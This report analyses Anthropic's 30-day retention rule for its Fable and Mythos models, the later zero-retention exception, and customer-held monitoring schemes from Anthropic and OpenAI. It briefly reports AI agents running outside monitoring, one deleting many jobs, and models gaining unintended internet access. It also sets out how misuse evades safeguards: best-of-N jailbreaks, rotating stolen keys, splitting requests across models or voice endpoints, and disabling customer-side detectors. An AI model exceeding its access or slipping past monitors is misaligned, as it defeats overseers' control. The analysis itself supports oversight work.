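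Anthropic has disclosed similar failures in other systems. Its filters for keeping certain harmful transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several model generations before anyone noticed. An employee's agents also ran outside the company's monitoring on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only after one of the agents deleted many jobs. Mowshowitz also cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

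In each case, a protection that Anthropic thought was working had failed without producing an alert. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have gotten around Anthropic's classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance the person had found a way to avoid the classifiers completely, rather than a prompt that defeats them.

He also credits Anthropic with disclosing so much, and says he would have expected mistakes at least this bad. Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's record is worse than its competitors', since a company that never looked for such gaps, or never disclosed them, would look better.

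Outside reviewers could test Anthropic's conclusions about the gap, but the published reviews focus on other parts of the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can demand an external review but had not done so when the report came out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has since examined two sections. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

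Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer with similar access to the feedback platforms could read the remaining 348 red-teaming transcripts and measure how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful requests.

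## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the misuse it targets

Anthropic could search eleven months of contractor conversations because it had kept them. It had no such archive for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and on June 9, 2026, it stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models. That day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and designated both "covered models", its term for models capable enough to need extra rules. Every platform offering them had to store prompts and answers for 30 days. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

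The rule changed nothing for most users. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR) already had 30-day retention. The rule affected organizations with ZDR on Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. They could keep ZDR for older models but not for covered ones. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* stated that "These policies follow the model," presenting the rule as uniform across platforms.

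### Turning retention on

A customer who already has ZDR has to turn retention on before using a covered model. Where they do this depends on the platform.

| Platform | Where the customer turns retention on |
|---|---|
| Claude API, and Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | The project or account |
| Google's Agent Platform | The customer's cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | The Azure subscription; a customer with ZDR needs a separate one |
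| Claude Enterprise with ZDR | The whole organization, or a separate test organization |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, follows the setting of the workspace or cloud account it runs in.

A workspace is a part of a company's account with its own API keys. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an administrator or owner opens the data retention page, chooses the workspace, selects 30-day retention and accepts an addition to the contract. Zero data retention then stops applying to that workspace, while the company's other workspaces keep it. The default workspace follows the organization-wide setting, so a company that wants retention for only part of its work has to create another workspace.

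If retention is off, a request to a covered model returns an error. An auditor can easily test this by sending Fable a harmless request from a ZDR workspace. If Fable answers, either Anthropic has authorized that organization to use it with ZDR or the rule has a gap. An error wouldn't show that anyone analyzes the conversations Anthropic stores.

The change usually takes effect immediately but can take up to an hour. It applies only to new requests, so a customer who has used Claude under ZDR for two years has no stored history when monitoring starts, and Anthropic can't easily tell which of the customer's requests are unusual.

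On Anthropic's own API, the retention setting covers requests to every model in the workspace, including older ones, whereas on Bedrock AWS keeps Fable traffic but nothing from Opus 4.8 in the same project. A customer on Anthropic's API can still use Fable in one workspace and Opus in another that has zero data retention (ZDR). Someone who wanted to hide a project could ask Fable only the hardest questions and do the rest with Opus, so Anthropic would keep only a few isolated requests. The separate Azure subscription allows the same split.

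Anthropic and AWS also described the rule differently at launch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that Bedrock customers' retained data would stay in their AWS environment, while AWS required those customers to let AWS share the data with Anthropic. A customer who read only Anthropic's help page could have approved Fable in the mistaken belief that Anthropic would not receive the data.

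### Who can read the stored conversations

In June, Anthropic promised that its employees couldn't see a stored conversation unless its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open it, using tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Anthropic has since loosened the wording. It still promises a small group of reviewers and a tamper-proof log, but it now gives a flag for potential harm as one example of a reason for human review. It has also removed the promise about the tools from the page, though it may still use them.

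The exceptions to deletion after 30 days have changed too. Originally, Anthropic could keep data longer if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. Now it can keep data that an automated system has flagged, even without an investigation. Anthropic calls such cases rare but gives no figure. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*, citing The Verge, puts the limit for flagged content at two years.

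### Why Anthropic wants to look at requests together

Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it isn't enough. The company has given three main examples of such misuse, which don't all require the same amount of storage to detect.

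One is repeated rewording. In a technique called best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. If each variation has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each prompt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that stops 99% of these prompts would therefore do very well in a test of single requests but still fail to stop a persistent attacker.

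But a provider could notice this attack without storing any text by counting each account's blocked requests, since the count would rise quickly. OpenAI does something similar for cyber requests under ZDR, where it can cut off access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Stored text mainly helps with the one variation that succeeded, which may look harmless on its own but clearly isn't when read alongside the 299 blocked versions of the same question.

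Stolen credentials are harder to spot, because the requests come from a legitimate customer's account. Suppose a company normally makes 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 500, and a thief adds 200. On any one day, the extra requests are well within normal variation. Over *n* days, however, the thief's total grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation in the company's total grows only with √n. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

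200n ÷ (500√n) = 0.4√n

After 30 days this comes to about 2.2, which is enough to justify a closer look. The calculation assumes that each day varies independently. It also assumes that the company's own use isn't growing, which is doubtful for most companies using AI. It needs only daily counts, which Anthropic has to collect for billing. Stored text could reveal the thief much sooner, because a few requests about breaking into networks would stand out in the account of a company that uses Claude to answer questions about hotel bookings.

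The best argument for keeping content is that it helps detect campaigns split across sessions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Both questions are routine for a security engineer, and neither would necessarily trigger a classifier. A count of flags could therefore stay at zero, and the number of requests could be tiny. To connect the two conversations, a monitoring system needs information about the content of both.

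A provider may not need to keep every word of an interaction. One of Anthropic's methods compares summaries of interactions, and a provider could keep those and delete the originals. However, a summary written before anyone knows what to look for may omit a detail that matters later, such as the name of the target.

### What revealed the misuse in practice

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them are relevant to the argument for retention.

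| Operation | Route to Claude | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba copying Claude's reasoning | Thousands of fraudulent accounts | Probably account metadata |
| One person attacking European political organizations | API keys stolen from customers | Not stated |
| Data thieves linked to a group called ShinyHunters | Included API keys stolen from victims | Not stated |
| Dating apps with AI posing as people | API access through resellers and proxies | Not stated |
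| A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | A ZDR service | A blocked biology request |

Alibaba's operation was the largest attempt to copy Claude that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to it between May and July 2026. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Many small companies' software would make that many requests, so no single account had to stand out. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

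Anthropic says it finds networks like this by looking for irregular activity in metadata, which is information about requests other than their text. It then tries to attribute the whole network to one organization so that it can act against all the accounts together. The case strongly supports comparing accounts, but it is weaker evidence for storing prompts, since a provider could keep metadata under many zero-data-retention contracts.

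The text would still have helped, because Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and a search across accounts could find that repetition. A provider could even search for matching hashes, the scrambled form OpenAI suggests for user identifiers, though changing one word would defeat an exact match. Anthropic also has classifiers for this kind of copying, but doesn't specify which method caught Alibaba.

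The attacks with stolen keys fit Anthropic's argument well. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker rotated between keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' own, and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

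Thirty days of storage would have captured most or all of either campaign. But if a campaign ran for several months, a reviewer who looked only at the end would find the earliest records already deleted. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it detected these attackers or whether any of the stolen keys belonged to ZDR customers. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the attackers would have gone undetected for longer under ZDR, or whether Anthropic caught them by other means, such as a customer's complaint about a bill.

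The dating apps are the clearest example of misuse that is hard to recognize from a single exchange. Over two weeks in April 2026, an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or the payments, and that Claude appeared to be playing a character in an ordinary companion app. Anthropic learned this by sampling the exchanges, which it could not have done if it had discarded them.

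In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a virology platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content of their requests.

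The real-time classifier, which needs no stored history, triggered the investigation, but it couldn't have revealed the rest of the operation. The platform's developers also used Claude outside the ZDR service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts, and Anthropic learned that the developers regarded the researchers as customers sensitive to its classifiers. Anthropic's description suggests that the blocked request also came by an unusual route, which may be why its staff could read it. If everyone had stayed on the ZDR service, Anthropic might have had little to investigate beyond the blocked request.

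Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through ZDR partners. The developers had also built a way to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not see what happened on that model, however much of its own data it retained.

Apart from one copying case, the operations in the September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the 30-day rule doesn't cover and customers can still use with ZDR. The report is good evidence that misuse can spread across requests, but it doesn't show that the rule has caught any.

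Fable had also been on sale for less than three months of the period. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the lack of malicious cyber activity on Fable, and one case supports this. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because it judged their defenses weaker. But the cyber safeguards that deterred Zhipu work on Fable's answers, and there is no sign that Zhipu cared about retention.

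Anthropic still has a reasonable argument for starting with its strongest models. If stricter rules push attackers towards weaker models, the attackers get less help, even though the misuse continues. The threat report describes a bird flu researcher who did all the high-risk work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models would have blocked it. Anthropic judged that these two models provided mainly clerical help.

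### Confidentiality, breaches and Microsoft's lawyers

The Bedrock customers' complaint about having to revise their privacy agreements was common. Some customers also work under rules that limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Those rules don't permit Anthropic's approved reviewers to read it, however few or careful they may be.

For many customers, the obstacle to adopting models with 30-day retention is more likely to be existing contracts and internal policies, which they can change only slowly, than privacy law. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy rules, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. That claim is too sweeping, because European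 law allows a company to have a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract. Anthropic also offers covered models, with 30-day retention, under the agreements that US health privacy law requires.

A hacker who broke into the archive could also take up to 30 days of a customer's work, and up to two years of flagged conversations if Anthropic can keep them that long. Classifiers sometimes flag legitimate work, so those conversations could include a drug company's vaccine research or a bank's review of its own security flaws.

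Anthropic lets eligible customers encrypt stored data with their own keys and see a log of who accessed it. These controls are useful against a curious employee but give less protection if an attacker takes over the monitoring system, which must be able to read the text.

Microsoft's reported restriction on its employees' use of Fable 5 drew a lot of attention, partly because the company was selling the model to its own customers through Foundry. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Reuters reported the restriction on June 10, the day after launch. Windows Report adds that Microsoft worried about employees accidentally sharing customer information, business plans or code. Both accounts rely on the same article in The Verge, so they don't independently confirm the restriction. A temporary restriction during a legal review shows that a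 company with many lawyers and its own AI business couldn't approve the terms immediately, but it doesn't mean that Microsoft found the policy unsafe.

In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to keep ZDR on its most advanced models. This competition can also undermine safety, because if a bank moves from Fable to a model whose developer monitors less, the rule has reduced total monitoring.

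### The September exception

On September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic relaxed it, announcing that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until it had finished Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Before the announcement, Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that international regulators consider important to the global financial system.

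The announcement contains both the exception and the best argument against it. Anthropic explained that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, and that thefts of enterprise customers' credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring. But it let some enterprise customers go without that storage for several months, including on a new model, before the replacement existed.

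There are decent reasons to think the added risk was small. Anthropic or the cloud provider chooses which organizations are eligible, and those organizations may use ZDR only for their own internal business applications. That should keep out unknown individuals who just sign up and pay. Real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement from a customer who misuses it.

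These conditions protect much less against stolen keys. A thief who steals an approved bank's key gets the bank's access to Fable, and the bank's good reputation makes the account look less suspicious. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse only if it notices the misuse, which is harder without stored conversations.

The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* also allows ZDR beyond internal applications. Certain products built on Claude can offer ZDR on Fable to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. This puts another company between Anthropic and the user. The virology platform's users had reached older Claude models through ZDR partners, so this arrangement deserves closer checking than a bank's internal chatbot. The agreed terms might address the problem, for example by requiring partners to verify who their customers are,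 but Anthropic hasn't published those terms.

After September, Anthropic's real-time classifiers could still protect Fable equally everywhere, if they run wherever Anthropic says they do, but monitoring that relies on stored conversations no longer could. That monitoring doesn't cover an approved ZDR customer during the exception, even though the model name, the endpoint and perhaps the cloud company are the same as for a customer with full retention.

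Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many organizations qualified or what share of Fable's traffic they produce. A few organizations could produce a large share, because the companies that pressed hardest for ZDR include some of the world's biggest software buyers.

### The position for Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, it designated the model as covered, so 30-day retention is the default. By late November, it had extended the ZDR option, originally an exception for earlier models, to Fable 5.2.

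| Model | Covered since (2026) | ZDR for eligible customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | Yes, for a limited time |
| Fable 5.1 | August 31 | Yes, for a limited time |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Yes, for a limited time |
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same dates as the matching Fable | Not part of the announced option |

Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic also dropped the requirement for Mythos, but Anthropic names only the Fable models. Keeping the requirement for Mythos would make sense, since Mythos lacks some of Fable's extra safeguards.

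Anthropic's November page still includes the June statements that the policies follow the model and that ZDR "is not available" where customers can use covered models. The exception appears further down the page, so a customer's security team or an outside auditor who stopped reading before it would wrongly conclude that Anthropic stores every Fable conversation for 30 days. Anthropic is more precise in its workspace instructions, which rule out ZDR for covered models unless Anthropic has expressly authorized an organization to use it.

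Anthropic has not given an end date for the exception. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. The system still didn't support Microsoft Foundry two days later, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). A Foundry customer with permission to use Fable 5.2 under ZDR therefore had neither the 30-day archive nor its replacement.

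## Monitoring that leaves the data with the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the replacement that Foundry customers were still waiting for, keeps a history of a customer's conversations in storage the customer owns. OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced EFS. In both systems, software searches the history for signs of misuse that can't be seen in any single request, and the developer's staff can't read the history.

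If this works, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) gain cross-request detection, and a bank doesn't have to hand its prompts to another company. But the developer has to show that a safeguard works on conversations its own staff can't open.

### One alert in each system

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank. On Monday the thief asks the model how a certain remote-login product checks passwords, and on Thursday how long a new administrator account usually goes unnoticed. A security engineer might ask either question. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic's September threat report includes a real operation that calls for detection across sessions. In it, an AI agent targeted roughly 50 organizations, handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

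If the bank uses OpenAI's models with storage the bank controls, its prompts and answers stay in that storage. Automated systems examine the two conversations together and raise an alert. According to OpenAI's August description, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The bank investigates using its own records. If it thinks the alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI the relevant text as part of an appeal.

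With EFS, the conversations also go to the bank's own storage. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of recent traffic and produces an alert called a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the safety cases developers write to justify a release. The alert contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can fetch it from storage or through an API and feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts. According to Abdullahi, the team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

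OpenAI gets a small signal automatically, while Anthropic seems to depend on the customer to tell it what happened. Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, so it can probably still ban an account for plainly dangerous requests. It is unclear whether Anthropic gets any automatic notice of a pattern across requests.

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-run version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays inside its environment. Anthropic designed the controls to work the same way on every platform, but on Bedrock AWS's system would have to catch the thief, so that system needs its own test.

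### The settings behind the names

OpenAI's API rules now divide PSP into two settings. Under ZDR with PSP, the customer must provide the storage and meet technical and operational requirements set out in a separate OpenAI guide. Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reads it unless the law requires human review.

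OpenAI can impose Private Retention by notifying a customer in writing that a model no longer qualifies for ZDR. Unlike Safety Retention, Private Retention doesn't require a reasonable need to investigate or prevent severe risk. OpenAI could therefore store the prompts of a bank that had arranged ZDR, even if nobody suspected the bank of anything.

In August, OpenAI said customers would control the keys to any content on its storage and that its staff would have no copy. Its current rules describe the logs as encrypted but don't specify who holds the keys. The exception for legally required human review would be hard to apply if only the customer could decrypt the text. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details of this setting.

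Private Retention may also keep less history than its name suggests. OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" from the decisions endpoint, and that the same policy applies to the responses endpoint, but it doesn't give the sampling rate. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, it would have both of the thief's questions only 1% of the time. It would do better against a long project, keeping about six of 60 requests, but those might not be enough to reveal the project's purpose.

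Only the responses, chat completions and decisions endpoints qualify for Private Retention. Ten others, including realtime voice, qualify for ZDR but not Private Retention. OpenAI's rules don't cover what happens if a Private Retention customer uses one of those ten. OpenAI might refuse the request, continue to apply ZDR, or treat it as ordinary traffic that its staff may review. If ZDR continues, someone could avoid the cross-request search by speaking to the model instead of typing.

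Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options within EFS. A customer that turns on the storage but not the automated review presumably still lets Anthropic's staff look at flagged conversations. A coverage register that recorded only "EFS" would not show which options a customer had turned on.

Anthropic also said that none of the options would change model behavior, prices or rate limits, but they do remove some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its API refuses new batches under EFS, and a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) with covered models. Refusing batches inconveniences customers, but it avoids the gap that OpenAI leaves by accepting them under ZDR.

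The table compares the three arrangements as of early December 2026.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | The customer's cloud storage, if it chooses that option | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses that option | Not stated in the API rules | The customer, according to the August preview; not stated in the API rules |
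| Who runs the detector | Anthropic, or AWS and Google on the services they run | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the developer receives | The customer's report; any automatic signal not stated | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Who can restrict the account | Not stated; presumably the company running the service | OpenAI | OpenAI |
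| Endpoints | On Anthropic's own API, the messages endpoint with some features excluded; no new batches | At most the 13 that qualify for ZDR | Responses, chat completions, decisions |
| Platforms | Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock, Google Cloud; Foundry to follow | OpenAI's API; other clouds not stated | OpenAI's API; other clouds not stated |
| Status | Public beta for eligible customers | Listed in the API rules; breadth of rollout not stated | Listed in the API rules; breadth of rollout not stated |
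| Optional? | Yes, each of the three controls | Ordinary ZDR is still listed beside it; customer storage is compulsory with PSP | OpenAI can require it |

Both systems extend cross-request detection only to the customers who use them. OpenAI still lists ordinary ZDR as a setting, and Anthropic's temporary exception still lets some customers use Fable with neither 30-day retention nor EFS. Customers who volunteer for extra monitoring are probably among the least likely to misuse a model. An attacker choosing between two banks' keys would do better with the key from the bank that hadn't signed up for monitoring.

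### Keeping staff out while letting software in

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which DeepLearning.AI published in early September, points out that a company's systems may be able to read conversations that its employees can't. A detector has to decrypt a conversation to search it, wherever the text is stored and whoever holds the key. The article also criticizes both companies for not disclosing their criteria for unsafe activity and notes that neither had published an independent audit.

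Customer-managed keys at least leave a record, because the customer's cloud logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* The feature exists to protect privacy, but an auditor could also use the log as evidence of coverage. If a bank made two million requests in a week and the log showed no attempt to unlock the history, the detector can't have read it. A logged operation is weaker evidence that the detector did read the history, because one operation may unlock thousands of records, and the log doesn't show whether the detector analyzed them properly.

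Hardware could give stronger evidence. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues for confidential computing and remote attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX. In confidential computing, the processor protects data even while working on it, so the people who run the machine can't read it. With remote attestation, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. The customer can compare that measurement with the one it expects to confirm that the detector is the approved version, not a modified copy that sends text to OpenAI.

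If part of the system ran on the customer's machines, OpenAI could use the same signature to check that the customer hadn't replaced the detector with one that never raises alerts. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem. Every update changes the measurement, so customers have to decide whether to trust the new version, and a detector that has to keep up with new jailbreaks may need updates every few days. OpenAI's August preview doesn't mention either technique as part of PSP.

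### Whether the history is complete and within reach

Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage. That implies that Anthropic (or AWS, on Bedrock) sends the records and can count how many it sent. After that, whether the detector can still read them depends on the customer. An engineer trying to save money might set the storage to delete everything after a week, or change a permission without realizing that the detector needs it. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* confirms that the customer can remove Anthropic's access to the key.

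Lost access is easy for the provider to notice, because the detector gets an error when it tries to read, but missing records are harder to notice. To detect them, the provider could keep a count of each day's records and a hash of them, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. When the detector returns to that day's records, it recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. The provider learns whether the history is complete without keeping any of the text. A hospital that deletes a patient's data for a legitimate reason would also cause a mismatch, so the system would need a way to record permitted deletions. Anthropic calls the records it sends to customers "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering, but neither company's announcement describes a check like this.

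The provider also has to decide what to do when the customer's storage fails. If it refuses further requests, a fault in a bank's storage can stop the bank's software. If it keeps answering, anyone who can break the connection to the storage can turn off cross-request detection. A reasonable compromise is to hold the encrypted records for an hour or two, keep trying to store them, and refuse requests to the most capable models if that fails. Anthropic already refuses requests to Fable from workspaces with the wrong retention setting. Neither its EFS announcement nor OpenAI's preview of PSP says whether requests are refused when a customer's storage stops working.

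Some content may never reach the customer's storage. The files feature, code execution and the connector to outside tools don't qualify for EFS, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block them. Each feature has its own data retention rules. If an attacker uploads a script as a file and refers to it only by its identifier, the file stays on Anthropic's servers while the rest of the conversation goes to the customer. Anthropic's feature table doesn't show whether the detector can match the file to the conversation. The table also covers only Anthropic's own API address, so a customer on Claude Platform on AWS can't assume that the same features work there or that batches are also refused.

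The length of the window also matters, because an attacker who asks one important question every three days leaves about ten in a 30-day window but only two or three in a seven-day one. The DeepLearning.AI article says customers will have to keep the data for 30 days. The detector's rolling window may be shorter, since Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't give its length.

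Keeping records for only a short time also limits later investigations like the one into the contractors' conversations. If a classifier failed for eleven months on an EFS route and the customer deleted its records after 30 days, about ten months of evidence would be gone. Anthropic could run a new search over the remaining records, but its staff couldn't read the conversations that the search flagged.

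Even with a complete history, someone has to read the alerts. As Help Net Security puts it, the alert queue is now the customer's to staff. Suppose the storage receives 99% of requests, the detector can read 98% of those, and the security team opens 60% of the alerts within a useful time. If the unread alerts are spread evenly across the traffic, coverage is roughly

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 58%

The provider can measure the first two figures itself. It needs the customer's help with the third, unless it records when someone opens an alert. That record would be simple to add and would reveal nothing about the conversation.

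### Linking accounts that belong to different customers

Both companies justify their systems partly by the need to look across accounts. This is fairly straightforward within one bank, because the history from all its projects can be stored in the same place. But an attacker with stolen keys may rotate between keys from several customers, as the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's threat report did. Under EFS, each victim's storage could have held a fragment of that campaign.

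Neither announcement says whether a detector may combine conversations from different customers. OpenAI is in a somewhat better position because it receives the category and severity of every alert. If six customers' activity triggered severe cyber alerts in the same week, OpenAI could look for a connection. But that works only if each customer's activity is suspicious enough to trigger an alert on its own. Ten routine questions at each of six companies might trigger none, even if the 60 together would be alarming.

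Metadata can fill some of the gap, and Anthropic can presumably still search it for suspicious networks of accounts among EFS customers on its own services. It may have less information when the customer supplies other companies. In Anthropic's announcement, Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, says that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If the identities stay with Cognition, Anthropic can't link a suspicious user there to the same person's suspicious activity elsewhere.

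A detector could go further by taking a short fingerprint of each suspicious conversation and comparing it with fingerprints from other customers, without anyone needing to read the text. But fingerprints of a bank's conversations would then leave the bank's storage, which many of these customers wanted to prevent, and a fingerprint precise enough to match two attacks might also reveal the subject of one of them. The companies and their customers will have to choose how much to allow. Until they say what they chose, a coverage register should have separate columns for detection across one customer's requests and detection across requests from different customers.

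### Counting false alarms without reading the text

Anthropic says that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives among the flags. Under EFS, these reviewers work for the customer. That makes sense for a law firm with privileged documents, and a bank's security team is better placed to know whether a port scan was an authorized test.

Leaving the data with the customer makes the error rate much harder for the developer to know. With PSP, OpenAI sees the text behind an alert only if the customer decides to share it. Suppose PSP raises 200 alerts, customers share the text of 40, and 38 of those are false alarms. The share of false alarms among all 200 is then at least 19% and at most 99%. The range is wide because OpenAI heard nothing about the other 160 alerts. Honest customers may have ignored false alarms that had no consequences, and customers who were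 misusing the model had no reason to send proof of it.

Anthropic could do better if customers reported back on every alert. But a customer has an incentive to answer "false alarm", which closes the matter, because confirming misuse may lead to awkward questions from Anthropic or from a regulator who later asks to see the reports. Anthropic could reduce this problem by asking for a few structured facts instead of a verdict, such as whether the user had permission for a security test. It could also have an outside reviewer, cleared by the customer, read a random sample of the closed alerts.

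The detector's performance on customers whose conversations Anthropic can read is not a reliable guide to its performance elsewhere. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it catches 90% of accounts engaged in misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. If one account in 1,000 is engaged in misuse, about 47% of alerts are correct. If EFS customers are mostly banks and hospitals, and only one of their accounts in 100,000 is engaged in misuse, fewer than 1% of alerts are correct. The same detector could plausibly be useful on ordinary API traffic but send a bank's security team almost entirely false alarms.

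Missed misuse is harder still to measure. A reviewer can look into an alert, but nobody has a reason to open conversations that didn't cause one. Anthropic uncovered the dating-app deception by sampling exchanges. If the studio had used EFS with fully automated review, only its own staff, not Anthropic's, could have read that sample. A developer could estimate misses by running scripted misuse through a test account with EFS turned on and counting how much of it the detector catches, but this measures only the kinds of misuse the developer thought to script.

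### When the suspect works for the customer

Most companies would handle a rogue junior employee better than Anthropic could. A company's security team can read the conversation, check it against the employee's duties, revoke the login and call the police. Anthropic found that its enterprise customers had long monitored their staff for such risks and wanted help extending this to AI agents. Alerting the customer's security team directly should lead to faster action than alerting an Anthropic reviewer who doesn't know the employee.

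The arrangement fails if the suspect receives the alerts or administers the storage. That person could close an alert as a false alarm, shorten the retention period or remove the detector's access. The cloud's audit logs would probably record the last two actions, but the customer holds those logs too. Anthropic's announcement doesn't address this case. Banks handle similar problems by requiring two departments to approve a sensitive change. Anthropic could ask for a second contact outside the security team, such as the compliance office, and send every alert to both contacts.

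Sometimes the misuse is the company's own business, as it was for the dating-app studio and the virology platform in Anthropic's threat report. If a company like that had EFS, an alert would tip off the offender, who would then write the report to Anthropic. In these cases Anthropic has to rely mainly on screening customers before they join. Customers need its approval, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access. But Anthropic is also working to support third-party products that serve eligible customers, so it will sometimes have to trust another company's knowledge of who the users are.

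OpenAI has more options against an uncooperative customer. It receives the category and severity whether or not the customer replies, so it can restrict the account, but it might punish an innocent company based on evidence that OpenAI's staff have never seen. It could also move the customer to Private Retention, which puts the logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, where the customer's administrators presumably can't delete them. For severe risks, it could then impose Safety Retention and have its staff read flagged content. But a guilty customer would get advance notice of either retention change.

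## Building an inventory of every route to a model

None of these arrangements helps on a route that nobody has listed. Someone may eventually check a wrong entry in a coverage register and notice the error, but nobody has a reason to look for a missing row. A developer therefore has to find its routes before it can test them, and the people who open a new route may not be the people who run the safeguards.

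### Forgotten servers

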